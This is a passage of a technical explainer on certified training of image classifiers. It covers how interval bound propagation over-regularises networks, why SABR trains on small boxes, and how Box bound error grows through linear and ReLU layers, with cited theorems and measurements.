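# Over-regularisation in interval bound propagation training, and training on small parts of the input region

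## Training for provable robustness and how interval bounds are computed

Certified training methods train neural networks so that a computer can later prove, one input at a time, that small changes to the input will not change the network's answer. The most successful of these methods use interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every number inside the network with an interval certain to contain it. They train the network against the worst outcome these intervals allow. Intervals are quick to compute but usually wider than necessary, and training the network to keep them narrow reduces accuracy more than robustness alone would, a problem called over-regularisation. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) proposed SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions) as a remedy. SABR propagates only a small box around an altered input that already worsens the network's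 prediction, rather than the full set of allowed changes.

### Adversarial examples and the worst case

A classifier takes an input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, and computes one score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to raise the network's loss, often enough to change the prediction, even though a person would see little or no difference.

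Proving that a network is robust to slight changes in its input requires a definition of "slight", and the usual one is a box. Around an input $x$, the perturbation region $B(x)$ contains every input that differs from $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ in each coordinate, clipped to valid pixel values. The unclipped set is called an $\ell_\infty$ ball. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of $\epsilon = 8/255$ lets every pixel independently become brighter or darker by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. A network is robust at $x$ when it outputs the correct class $t$ everywhere in $B(x)$.

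Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training inputs themselves. Training for robustness minimises the average worst-case loss, that is, the highest loss the network incurs anywhere in the perturbation region. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit this min-max objective to Madry and colleagues (2018):

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), t)\Big]$$

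Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $f_\theta(x')$ for its logits at $x'$. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which for logits $y$ is

$$L(y,t) = \ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq t} e^{\,y_i-y_t}\Big).$$

The loss depends only on the differences $y_i - y_t$ between the wrong logits and the correct one. It is close to zero when every wrong logit is far below the correct one, and it increases with each difference.

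The outer minimisation uses ordinary gradient descent, but the inner maximum is hard to compute. Most networks in this literature use the ReLU, a unit that outputs $\max(0,z)$ for an input $z$ and so is either off (output zero) or on (output $z$). With every unit's state fixed, the network is a linear function and the largest logit difference is easy to find. But units can switch state within the perturbation region, and $n$ units that may do so allow up to $2^n$ combinations. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, as Kaulen and colleagues note, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Training would need to compute this maximum repeatedly for every image.

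Adversarial training settles for a lower bound. It searches for one bad input and trains on that. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point of the region and repeats the step

$$x_{n+1} = \Pi\big(x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x_n} L(f_\theta(x_n),t)\big).$$

Each coordinate moves by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any coordinate that has left the region back to the region's edge. The loss at the point PGD finds cannot exceed the worst-case loss, but it can be much lower. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a small convolutional network classifies a handwritten eight. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, a PGD attack with 200 iterations and ten random restarts found no image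 that the network misclassified, but exhaustive search found an image in the same region that the network classified as a two.

Certified training approaches the maximum from the other side. It computes a number that the worst-case loss can never exceed, and minimises that number instead:

$$L(f_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),t) \;\le\; \max_{x'\in B(x)} L(f_\theta(x'),t) \;\le\; L_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,t).$$

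If training makes the right-hand term low, the worst-case loss is guaranteed to be low, which no amount of PGD can establish. The drawback is the error in the bound, which is the gap between the middle and right-hand terms. Gradient descent minimises all of $L_{\mathrm{rob}}$, so it also changes the network to shrink this error.

### The Box rules

Box propagation is the simplest way to get an upper bound. It computes one interval per neuron, layer by layer, starting from the perturbation region. It helps to describe each interval by its centre $\bar{x}$ and its radius $\delta$ (half its width).

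A linear layer, such as a convolution, computes $Wx+b$. Its output box has centre $W\bar{x}+b$ and radius $|W|\delta$, where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. Moving input $j$ by up to $\delta_j$ moves output $i$ by up to $|W_{ij}|\delta_j$, and in the worst case all these movements are in the same direction. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the interval $[l,u]$ to $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$.

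If the intervals entering a layer contain every value their neurons can take, so do the intervals leaving it. The output intervals are therefore sound, meaning they always contain the true worst case. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, so it is practical to repeat at every training step.

Each rule gives the narrowest possible interval for the box it receives. The error comes from chaining them. Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each within $\epsilon$ of zero, and a network without ReLUs:

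$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2.$$

The first layer gives both $h_1$ and $h_2$ the interval $[-2\epsilon, 2\epsilon]$, which is exact for each neuron alone. The second layer adds the radii to get $4\epsilon$, but $h_1+h_2 = 2x_1$, so the output always lies within $[-2\epsilon, 2\epsilon]$. An output of $4\epsilon$ would require both neurons to equal $2\epsilon$ at once, which is impossible because $h_1$ reaches that value only when $x_2=\epsilon$ and $h_2$ only when $x_2=-\epsilon$. Box keeps one interval per neuron and doesn't record which values can occur together, so its bounds include combinations that no input produces. The pairs $(h_1,h_2)$ that do occur form a diamond with half the area of the square that Box passes on.

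Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove the general form of this for networks made only of linear layers. With two layers, the exact radius of each output is $\epsilon$ times the corresponding row sum of $|W_2W_1|$, while Box uses the row sums of $|W_2||W_1|$. Box can give a larger radius because it takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so terms of opposite sign can't cancel. In this example, $W_2W_1=(2,\,0)$ and $|W_2||W_1|=(2,\,2)$, so the exact radius is $2\epsilon$ and the Box radius is $4\epsilon$. They call the ratio of the exact width to the Box width tightness, which is 1 when Box is exact and one half here.

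If we add a bias of 1 to $h_1$, set $\epsilon=1$ and apply a ReLU, the ReLU's input interval is $[-1,3]$, with centre 1 and radius 2, and its output interval is $[0,3]$, with centre 1.5 and radius 1.5. Because the input interval contains zero, the unit may be on or off within the region, and it is called unstable. A stable ReLU either leaves its input interval unchanged, as with $[1,3]$, or maps it to the single value zero, as with $[-3,-1]$. The share of unstable units depends on the size of the input box, so the interval error in a ReLU network does not simply scale with the size of the region.

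### From intervals to a training loss

A proof of robustness needs every difference $y_i-y_t$ to stay below zero throughout the region. To bound these differences, Gowal and colleagues merge the last linear layer with the subtraction and apply the interval rule once to the combined weights. Subtracting the lowest possible $y_t$ from the highest possible $y_i$ can give a looser bound, for the same reason as in the two-neuron example. Suppose a neuron $h$ lies in $[0,3]$, the correct logit is $2h+1$ and the wrong one is $h$. The wrong logit can be as high as 3 and the correct one as low as 1, so bounding them separately gives an upper bound of 2, which doesn't prove robustness. Merging gives $-h-1$, which is never above $-1$.

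Write $u_i$ for the resulting upper bound on $y_i-y_t$. Since cross-entropy rises with every difference, inserting the upper bounds gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,t) = \ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq t} e^{\,u_i}\Big).$$

This is the robust cross-entropy loss, and IBP training minimises it using Box bounds over the whole perturbation region. In the example just given, the loss is 0.31 with the merged bound and 2.13 with the separate one. The network is the same in both cases, so the entire difference is bounding error, but gradient descent would adjust the weights to reduce it as if the network were less robust.

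Merging the last layer removes only the last of these errors. Müller and colleagues show a small network with one hidden layer in which the wrong logit minus the correct one has a maximum of $-0.3$ over all inputs in $[-1,1]^2$. The network is therefore robust, but Box gives an upper bound of 0.6. When training brings such bounds below zero on real images, the resulting network is easy to certify but markedly less accurate on unaltered inputs.

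### Incomplete and complete verifiers

After training, a verifier tries to prove that the network is robust at each test input. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) call a verifier sound if it proves only true properties and complete if it can prove every true property. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

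Box is sound but incomplete. DeepPoly is also incomplete, but it is more precise because it bounds each neuron above and below by a linear function of the previous layer and substitutes these bounds backwards until only the inputs remain. On the two-neuron example, the substitution yields $2x_1$, which gives the exact radius $2\epsilon$. DeepPoly still loses precision at unstable ReLUs. For an input $z$ in $[-1,3]$, it encloses the ReLU curve between the line $\tfrac34(z+1)$ above and a line $\alpha z$ below, with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

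Branch and bound removes this slack by splitting cases. It picks an unstable ReLU, treats "on" and "off" as two separate problems in which that unit is linear, bounds both, and splits again wherever the bound is still too weak. The property holds if every case ends in a proof, and fails if any case yields a real counterexample. *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes that the procedure is sound whenever the bounding step is sound, but not automatically complete, even after all possible splits. The verifier MN-BaB, by Ferrari and colleagues, adds constraints that tie several neurons together, which reduces the number of splits it needs. αβ-CROWN combines branch and bound with linear bounds that it tightens by gradient ascent on graphics processors. It took first place in the 2026 verification competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*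 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The field puts so much weight on soundness that the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict, while a correct one earns 10 and a timeout earns none.

### Accuracy measures, datasets and CNN7

Two numbers describe a certifiably trained network. Standard accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which, in addition, a verifier proves the classification correct throughout the perturbation region. (Older papers often give verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy.)

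Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. Even a complete verifier runs under a time limit, and an undecided input counts as a failure. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, then tried a weaker method, and counted any image still undecided as attackable. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the share of inputs at which the network is robust, and a better verifier can raise it without any change to the network. Accuracy under a PGD attack is an upper bound on that share.

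Most papers report the same five settings, the ones that Müller and colleagues used for SABR:

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Usual $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28×28, greyscale | 10 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs, 32×32, colour | 10 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | photographs, 64×64, colour | 200 | 1/255 |

The usual network is CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network with ReLUs. Shi, Wang and colleagues compared it with two more elaborate architectures, Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt, in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021). CNN7 had the lowest average verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 65.6% against 65.9% and 66.9%.

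### Origins of IBP training

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev made abstract interpretation usable as a training loss in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018). Abstract interpretation is a program analysis technique that runs a program on sets of values instead of single ones. Shi and colleagues credit Mirman, Gehr and Vechev with the first certifiably robust network trained on interval bounds, and Gowal and colleagues with making the approach effective.

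The second step, later the same year, relied largely on careful training. Besides merging the last layer, Gowal and colleagues mixed the robust loss with the ordinary one and raised $\epsilon$ slowly from zero, because training on the full region from the start was unstable. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they cut the best verified error from 78.22% to 67.96%. They found that a network can adapt during training until the otherwise loose interval bound becomes tight on it, whereas previous results had suggested that progress required tighter bounds that take more computation.

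Because $\epsilon$ was increased slowly, training took up to 3,200 passes over the data. Shi and colleagues traced part of the problem to the starting weights. Under the Box rules, a layer with $n$ inputs per neuron multiplies the expected interval width by $\tfrac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|$ at the start of training, where the $\tfrac12$ comes from the ReLU. With the common Xavier initialisation, this multiplier equals $\tfrac14\sqrt{n}$, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs, so the bounds are already very wide before training begins. Drawing the weights with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$ makes the multiplier exactly 1. Shi and colleagues combined this initialisation with batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's values) after every layer and two extra penalty terms while $\epsilon$ grows. Their best verified error was 65.03% after 160 passes, whereas earlier work had needed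 2,000 passes to reach 66.62%. Müller and colleagues later trained SABR on the same architecture with similar settings.

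## How interval error grows with the size of the input region

In an untrained network, halving the width of the input box halves the average width of the intervals in every later layer, because the multiplier that Shi and colleagues derived depends only on the weights. In a trained network, the ReLUs can pass on a larger share of the interval width when the box is large. Shrinking the box by a factor of ten can therefore shrink the output intervals by more than a factor of ten, which is the main theoretical argument for training on small boxes.

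### Linear layers

Müller and colleagues follow the box through the network one layer at a time. They define the growth rate of layer $i$ as its expected output radius divided by its input radius,

$$\kappa_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta_i]}{\delta_{i-1}},$$

where the expectation runs over the different box centres that reach the layer.

For a linear layer, the Box rule gives neuron $j$ the radius $\sum_k |W_{jk}|\,\delta_k$. If every incoming interval has the same radius $\delta$, this equals $\delta$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of row $j$, which is the sum of the row's absolute weights. The growth rate of a linear layer therefore depends only on its weights, not on the position or size of the box. The rates of successive layers multiply, so growth is exponential in depth. In the two-neuron example of the previous section, both layers have row norm 2, so the output radius is $2\cdot 2\,\epsilon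 = 4\epsilon$.

Growth is not the same thing as error, because the exact range of the output may grow too. The error is the part of the growth that no input can produce. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves a case in which all of the growth is error. For a chain of linear layers with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve distances, the Box radius grows exponentially with the number of layers even when the optimal bound doesn't grow at all. A small instance is the layer

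$$h_1 = \frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Applying this layer twice gives back the original $x_1$ and $x_2$, so ten such layers leave the input unchanged and the exact output radius is $\epsilon$. But each layer has row norm $\sqrt2$, so Box gives a radius of $(\sqrt2)^{10}\epsilon = 32\epsilon$.

Interval (Box) bounds are already loose in networks with random weights. Mao and colleagues calculate the expected tightness, defined as exact width divided by Box width, of a two-layer linear network with Gaussian weights. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the hidden width. At 500 hidden neurons, about the width of the last hidden layer in CNN7, it is 0.056, so the Box is about 18 times too wide. The ratio falls exponentially with depth. Multiplying all the weights by a constant scales both widths by the same factor, so the initialisation that Shi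 and colleagues proposed stops the boxes from exploding but doesn't make them tighter.

In a linear network, the exact radius and the Box radius are both proportional to $\epsilon$, so the gap between them is too. Making the box one tenth as wide cuts the error to one tenth and leaves the relative error unchanged. The same holds in a ReLU network as long as the box is too small to make any unit unstable. Only the ReLUs can make the error shrink more than proportionally.

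### The mean output radius of a ReLU layer

Suppose a ReLU receives an interval with centre $c$ and radius $\delta$. Its output radius depends on where the interval lies relative to zero:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{out}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \le -\delta \quad \text{(inactive)}\\[2pt] \tfrac12(c+\delta) & \text{if } -\delta < c < \delta \quad \text{(unstable)}\\[2pt] \delta & \text{if } c \ge \delta \quad \text{(active)}\end{cases}$$

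If the centres have probability density $p$, the mean output radius is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{\mathrm{out}}] = \int_{-\delta}^{\delta} \frac{c+\delta}{2}\,p(c)\,dc \;+\; \delta\,P(c>\delta).$$

For a tiny box, almost no unit is unstable. Active units keep the radius and inactive units reduce it to zero, so the growth rate equals the share of active units. For a huge box, every centre is close to zero compared with the radius, so every unit is unstable and outputs roughly $[0,\delta]$, which gives a growth rate of 0.5.

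Between these limits, the rate depends on how the centres are distributed. Shi and colleagues assume the centres are symmetric around zero, as they are at initialisation, and prove that the rate is exactly 0.5 for every box size. This follows from pairing a unit centred at $c>0$ with one centred at $-c$. If both are unstable, their output radii are $\tfrac12(\delta+c)$ and $\tfrac12(\delta-c)$, which sum to $\delta$. If neither is unstable, the radii are $\delta$ and 0, which also sum to $\delta$.

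In trained networks, the interval centres aren't symmetric about zero. Müller and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks trained for $\epsilon=2/255$. On single inputs, 26.2% of the ReLUs were active in the IBP-trained network, 35.9% in the SABR-trained one and 36.5% in one trained adversarially with PGD. Most centres are therefore negative in all three. Shi and colleagues attribute the imbalance in IBP training to the bounds themselves: an inactive unit has no interval error, so gradient descent tends to switch units off. In their CIFAR-10 network for $\epsilon=8/255$, 90.6% of the units were inactive without batch normalisation and 75.9% with it. Interval bounds can't be the only cause, though, since most units are also inactive in the PGD-trained network, which was trained without them.

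### Super-linear growth

Müller and colleagues prove that, under a negative lean, the mean output radius grows super-linearly in the input radius. Their theorem assumes that a centre at $-z$ is more likely than one at $+z$ for every $z>0$. For any two radii $\delta' > \delta$, it then states that

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta'_{\mathrm{out}}] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[\delta_{\mathrm{out}}] + (\delta'-\delta)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\delta}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_{\mathrm{out}}].$$

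In other words, the curve of output radius against input radius lies above each of its tangents, so it bends upwards everywhere.

The proof differentiates the mean output radius twice. The first derivative is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\delta}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_{\mathrm{out}}] = \tfrac12\,P(-\delta<c<\delta) + P(c>\delta).$$

If the input radius increases slightly, the output radius of each active unit increases by the same amount, that of each unstable unit by half as much, and that of each inactive unit not at all. The second derivative is

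$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\delta^2}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_{\mathrm{out}}] = \tfrac12\big(p(-\delta)-p(\delta)\big).$$

Only units that are just becoming unstable change the curve's slope. A unit centred at $-\delta$ goes from inactive to unstable, which raises its slope from 0 to ½, while a unit centred at $+\delta$ goes from active to unstable, which lowers its slope from 1 to ½. The curve therefore steepens when more units are centred at $-\delta$ than at $+\delta$.

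Müller and colleagues also solve the case of a piecewise-uniform distribution. Let the density be 0.75 on $[-1,0)$ and 0.25 on $(0,1]$, so that a quarter of the centres are positive. For $\delta\le 1$, the negative unstable units contribute

$$0.75\int_{-\delta}^{0}\frac{c+\delta}{2}\,dc = 0.1875\,\delta^2,$$

and the positive unstable units happen to contribute the same amount, because they are rarer but wider. The active units contribute $0.25(1-\delta)\,\delta$. The sum is

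$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{\mathrm{out}}] = 0.125\,\delta^2 + 0.25\,\delta.$$

Once $\delta$ exceeds 1, every unit is unstable and the formula becomes $0.5\,\delta - 0.125$.

| Input radius | Inactive | Unstable | Active | Mean output radius | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.25% | 1% | 24.75% | 0.0025 | 0.251 |
| 0.1 | 67.5% | 10% | 22.5% | 0.026 | 0.263 |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.156 | 0.313 |
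| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.875 | 0.488 |

Widening the box from 0.1 to 1 makes the output about 14 times wider (0.375 against 0.026). The effect is larger when more of the centres are negative. Müller and colleagues plot the curve for normally distributed centres with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, of which 2.3% are positive. With those centres, the same tenfold widening makes the output about 42 times wider.

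The effect compounds over several layers. Suppose each ReLU layer has the piecewise-uniform centres above and is followed by a linear layer with row norm 4, so that a tiny box keeps its size from one pair of layers to the next. After six pairs, an input radius of 0.1 becomes 0.14 and an input radius of 1 becomes 32.5, so a tenfold difference at the input becomes a roughly 230-fold difference at the output. The ratio between the two radii is bounded, however, because with centres that lean negative the ReLU rate never exceeds 0.5, which is twice the rate for a tiny box in this example. Six pairs can therefore multiply the original ratio of ten by at most $2^6=64$, and once all units are unstable, further growth is linear.

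The theorem covers a single ReLU layer, with one radius for all units and an assumed distribution of centres. In a real network, the radii differ between units after the first layer and may be related to the centres. Müller and colleagues extend the result to a whole network by multiplying the layers' growth rates, which is a reasonable approximation but not part of the proof. The theorem also describes how the box grows, not how the error grows. For a single ReLU the Box rule is exact, so the true range of its output grows super-linearly too.

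### Measured row norms

Müller and colleagues measured the row norms of networks trained with PGD, SABR and IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They merged each batch normalisation with the layer before it, since its rescaling also changes the width of intervals. The mean row norms, layer by layer, were:

| Layer | PGD | SABR | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 4.56 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Convolution 2 | 11.88 | 3.21 | 2.54 |
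| Convolution 3 | 11.29 | 4.19 | 17.81 |
| Convolution 4 | 20.86 | 4.48 | 6.60 |
| Convolution 5 | 22.47 | 5.62 | 31.77 |
| Fully connected 1 | 30.60 | 19.52 | 32.25 |
| Fully connected 2 | 40.07 | 34.32 | 97.20 |

IBP and SABR training both bring the first layer's norm below 1, so this layer narrows the box on average. The effect is much weaker in later layers. The last layer's mean norm is more than twice as large in the IBP-trained network as in the PGD-trained one, and the largest row norm in the fifth convolution is 272.5, compared with 61.3 in the PGD-trained network. Müller and colleagues write that most layers have growth rates between 10 and 100. This is true of the PGD-trained network, where six of the seven layer means fall in that range, but in the SABR-trained network only two do.

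Multiplying the seven means gives about 350 million for PGD, 19 million for IBP and 170,000 for SABR. The ReLU layers could not plausibly offset the growth for PGD. Even if each of the six halved the radius, the box would still grow by a factor of more than five million.

However, the comparison between IBP and SABR is misleading. By this measure, intervals should widen over a hundred times more in the IBP-trained network, yet its Box loss on the full region is far lower. This is probably because a row norm equals the growth rate only when all the incoming intervals are equally wide. In the IBP-trained network, 73% of the ReLUs are inactive over the whole perturbation region and output an interval of width zero. The weights applied to those outputs add nothing to the next box's width, no matter how large they are.

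### Robust loss against box size

Row norms show how linear layers would treat an idealised box. For complete networks, Müller and colleagues computed the robust cross-entropy loss for boxes of increasing size around the original inputs, with each size given as a ratio $\lambda$ of the full radius. When $M$, the largest of the upper bounds $u_i$ on the logit differences, is positive, the loss for $n$ classes lies between $M$ and $M+\ln n$, so with ten classes it exceeds $M$ by at most about 2.3.

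One comparison measured the loss of an IBP-trained network and a SABR-trained network on boxes of different sizes. For both networks, the loss grew roughly exponentially with box size. On the full region ($\lambda=1$), the SABR-trained network had a much higher loss than the IBP-trained one. But at the box size each was trained on, $\lambda=0.05$ for SABR and $\lambda=1$ for IBP, the SABR-trained network had a significantly lower loss, which was also closer to its loss on unaltered inputs.

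Müller and colleagues repeated the calculation with the more precise DeepPoly bounds, which significantly reduced the loss of the SABR-trained network but not that of the IBP-trained one. The researchers also moved the boxes from the original inputs to adversarial examples. This raised the loss, particularly for small boxes, but the effect was much smaller than that of changing the training method or the verifier.

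In the PGD-trained network, the error grew only slightly faster than linearly. Müller and colleagues attribute this to its many unstable ReLUs. Over the full region, 65.5% of its units are unstable, compared with 3.67% for SABR and 1.18% for IBP, and the share is especially large in later layers. Once a unit is unstable, widening its input by some amount always widens its output by half that amount. The output width of a layer made up mostly of such units therefore grows linearly, as in the last two rows of the piecewise-uniform example. The PGD-trained network also has large row norms from the second layer on, so even a small input box is wide by the time it reaches the later layers. In the IBP-trained network, most units are still inactive and can become unstable as the box grows.

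This explanation fits the PGD curve better than the IBP curve. A ReLU layer's growth rate is roughly its share of active units plus half its share of unstable ones. For the PGD-trained network, this estimate rises from 0.37 for a tiny box to 0.48 for the full region. For the IBP-trained network, it stays at 0.26 because few units become unstable and about half of those were active before. Based on these averages, the IBP-trained network should have the straighter curve.

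The curvature must therefore come from something the averages leave out. The few units that switch on may feed into the very large weights that appear in the later layers' row norms. The loss function can also add curvature, because when all the bounds are well below zero, cross-entropy is approximately the sum of $e^{u_i}$ and grows exponentially even if the radius grows linearly. The loss curves don't distinguish between these causes. Exponential growth has been observed in particular trained networks, but the theorem supports only the weaker claim that ReLU layers with a negative lean push growth above linear.

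Mao and colleagues checked the error more directly. They trained a small three-layer convolutional network on MNIST at $\epsilon=0.05$, with PGD and with IBP, and used an exact solver to find its true tightness at different radii. This differed from the tightness of an infinitesimally small box by at most 0.5% up to the training radius, and by 2.2% at twice that radius. In this small network, the Box radius and the exact radius therefore grew almost in proportion, so a smaller box reduced the absolute error but left the relative error nearly unchanged.

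## What training on the full region does to a network

IBP training can lower its loss by fitting the data better or by making the output intervals narrower. When the intervals are wide, narrowing them lowers the loss far more than fitting the data better does. Narrowing them also changes the weights in ways that robustness alone wouldn't require.

### The accuracy term and the robustness term

Each upper bound $u_i$ on a logit difference $y_i-y_t$ is the top of an interval, so it equals the interval's centre $\bar y_i$ plus its radius $\delta_i$. The robust loss becomes

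$$L_{\mathrm{rob}} = \ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq t} e^{\,\bar y_i+\delta_i}\Big).$$

The centre is roughly the logit difference at the middle of the input box, which in IBP training is the unaltered image. Linear layers and stable ReLUs preserve centres exactly. Only unstable ReLUs shift them, and IBP-trained networks have few of those. Müller and colleagues therefore treat the centre as an accuracy term and the radius as a robustness term. When the largest sum of the two is positive, Box fails to certify the image, and the limits on the loss given in the previous section for $n$ classes become

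$$\max_{i\neq t}(\bar y_i+\delta_i) \;<\; L_{\mathrm{rob}} \;<\; \ln n + \max_{i\neq t}(\bar y_i+\delta_i).$$

The largest sum therefore nearly determines the loss of such an image, and these images dominate the average loss.

The loss has the same derivative with respect to $\bar y_i$ and $\delta_i$, so cutting the radius by one unit lowers the loss as much as moving the wrong logit one unit further below the correct one. Suppose a network with two classes has a centre of −2 and a radius of 5 for some image. It classifies the image correctly, with an ordinary loss of 0.13, but the robust loss is 3.05. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a factor $s$ multiplies both the centre and the radius by $s$, so the robust loss becomes $\ln(1+e^{3s})$, which falls as $s$ shrinks. At $s=0$ the robust loss is 0.69, but the output no longer depends on the input, and the ordinary loss has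 also risen to 0.69. If the radius were 1, the centre and radius would sum to −1, and increasing $s$ would lower both losses.

A large radius thus puts the robust loss in conflict with the ordinary one. To avoid this conflict, training has to shrink the radius relative to the margin. The radius has two parts. One is real variation of the logits within the perturbation region, which any robust network must limit. Müller and colleagues expect even this to reduce accuracy somewhat, because a robust network has to disregard fine detail in the image. The other part is width that no input can produce, and training the network to remove it causes over-regularisation.

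### Weights that make Box exact

Mao and colleagues worked out which weights remove the second part completely. They study deep linear networks, which are chains of weight matrices without ReLUs. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but a ReLU network behaves like one on any box too small to switch a unit on or off. For $L$ layers and a vector $\epsilon$ of input radii, the exact and Box radii from the first section become

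$$\big|W_L\cdots W_2W_1\big|\,\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad |W_L|\cdots|W_2||W_1|\,\epsilon.$$

Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if, for every input box, the interval bounds computed layer by layer equal the tightest possible interval bounds on its output. Networks with only non-negative weights have this property, but they are much less expressive.

In a two-layer network, a path from input $j$ through hidden neuron $k$ to output $i$ contributes the product $W^{(2)}_{ik}W^{(1)}_{kj}$. For each input and output, the exact radius uses the absolute value of the sum of these products, whereas Box uses the sum of their absolute values. The two radii are equal if and only if no two paths between the same input and output have products of opposite signs. In the two-neuron example from the first section, both paths from $x_1$ have the product 1, but the paths from $x_2$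 have the products 1 and −1. These cancel, so $x_2$ has no effect on the output, but it accounts for half of the Box radius.

This condition restricts what the network can compute. Take two inputs $j,j'$ and two outputs $i,i'$, and suppose all the weights on the paths between them are nonzero. For any hidden neuron $k$, the product of the four path products is

$$\big(W^{(2)}_{ik}\,W^{(2)}_{i'k}\,W^{(1)}_{kj}\,W^{(1)}_{kj'}\big)^2 > 0.$$

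If Box is exact, each path product has the same sign as the matching entry of $W_2W_1$. The product of the four entries where any two rows and two columns meet must then be positive, so any three of their signs determine the fourth. Choosing the signs in one row and one column of a $d\times d$ matrix therefore fixes all the others, so only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ signs are free. For $d=10$, that is 19 out of 100.

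In a classifier, any two logits must therefore respond to every input coordinate in the same direction, or to every coordinate in opposite directions. With ten classes, at least five logits would have to respond in the same direction as each other to each pixel, and could differ only in how strongly they respond. The restriction is stricter with more layers, because more path products have to share a sign.

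A network can get around the rule by setting some weights to zero. The functions $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ have the signs $+,+$ and $+,-$, which violate the rule. But a network can compute each function in its own hidden neuron and pass it on unchanged, and Box is then exact because each output has only one path from each input. An inactive ReLU also removes paths, which may be another reason, besides the one Shi and colleagues give, why IBP training produces so many inactive units. Removing paths in either way reduces the network's capacity, since it can no longer combine the same hidden neurons into many different outputs.

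### Tightness before training

Few networks satisfy the condition exactly, so Mao and colleagues use tightness (0.5 in the two-neuron example) to measure how close a network comes to it. For ReLU networks, they use the tightness for an infinitesimally small box, where no unit switches between active and inactive. On small CIFAR-10 networks, this local value differed from the true tightness at larger radii by less than 0.3% after PGD training and was about 1.2% too high after IBP training.

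The low tightness of untrained networks, mentioned in the previous section, follows from an exact formula. For two linear layers with independent Gaussian weights and $w$ hidden neurons, the ratio of the expected radii is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{w+1}{2}\big)}{w\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{w}{2}\big)} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2w}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The square root arises because a sum of $w$ terms with random signs grows like $\sqrt w$, whereas the sum of their absolute values grows like $w$. Adding ReLUs raises the ratio by a factor of about $\sqrt2$, from 0.056 to 0.079 for 500 neurons, because half of the hidden neurons are off and fewer terms remain to cancel.

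Depth reduces tightness much faster than width does. The tightness of an $L$-layer network is at most that of a two-layer network as wide as its narrowest hidden layer, raised to the power $\lfloor L/2\rfloor$. For six layers and a narrowest width of 500, this limit is 0.0002. Doubling the width of a two-layer network multiplies its tightness by about 0.7, whereas adding two layers of width 500 multiplies the limit by 0.056.

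### A theorem on IBP training and tightness

Mao and colleagues prove that the interval part of the loss pushes tightness upwards in deep linear networks. Let $R(\epsilon)$ be the average IBP loss at radius $\epsilon$, so that $R(0)$ is the ordinary loss, and let $\theta$ be the weights. The theorem's conclusion is

$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta\big(R(\epsilon)-R(0)\big),\; \nabla_\theta\,\text{tightness} \big\rangle \;\le\; 0.$$

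Tightness never increases in the same direction as the extra loss due to the box, so a small gradient step that reduces this extra loss raises tightness or leaves it unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover the effect of minimising $R(0)$, which IBP training also does.

The theorem rests on several assumptions. Write $W^*=|W_L\cdots W_1|$ for the exact matrix and $W^\dagger=|W_L|\cdots|W_1|$ for the Box matrix. Input values must lie between −1 and 1, all entries of $W^\dagger$ must be positive, and tightness must be homogeneous, meaning that the ratio of $W^*$ to $W^\dagger$ is the same positive number in every entry. (The two-neuron example fails here, because its ratio is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.) In relative terms, the exact matrix must also react less to changes in the weights than the Box matrix does:

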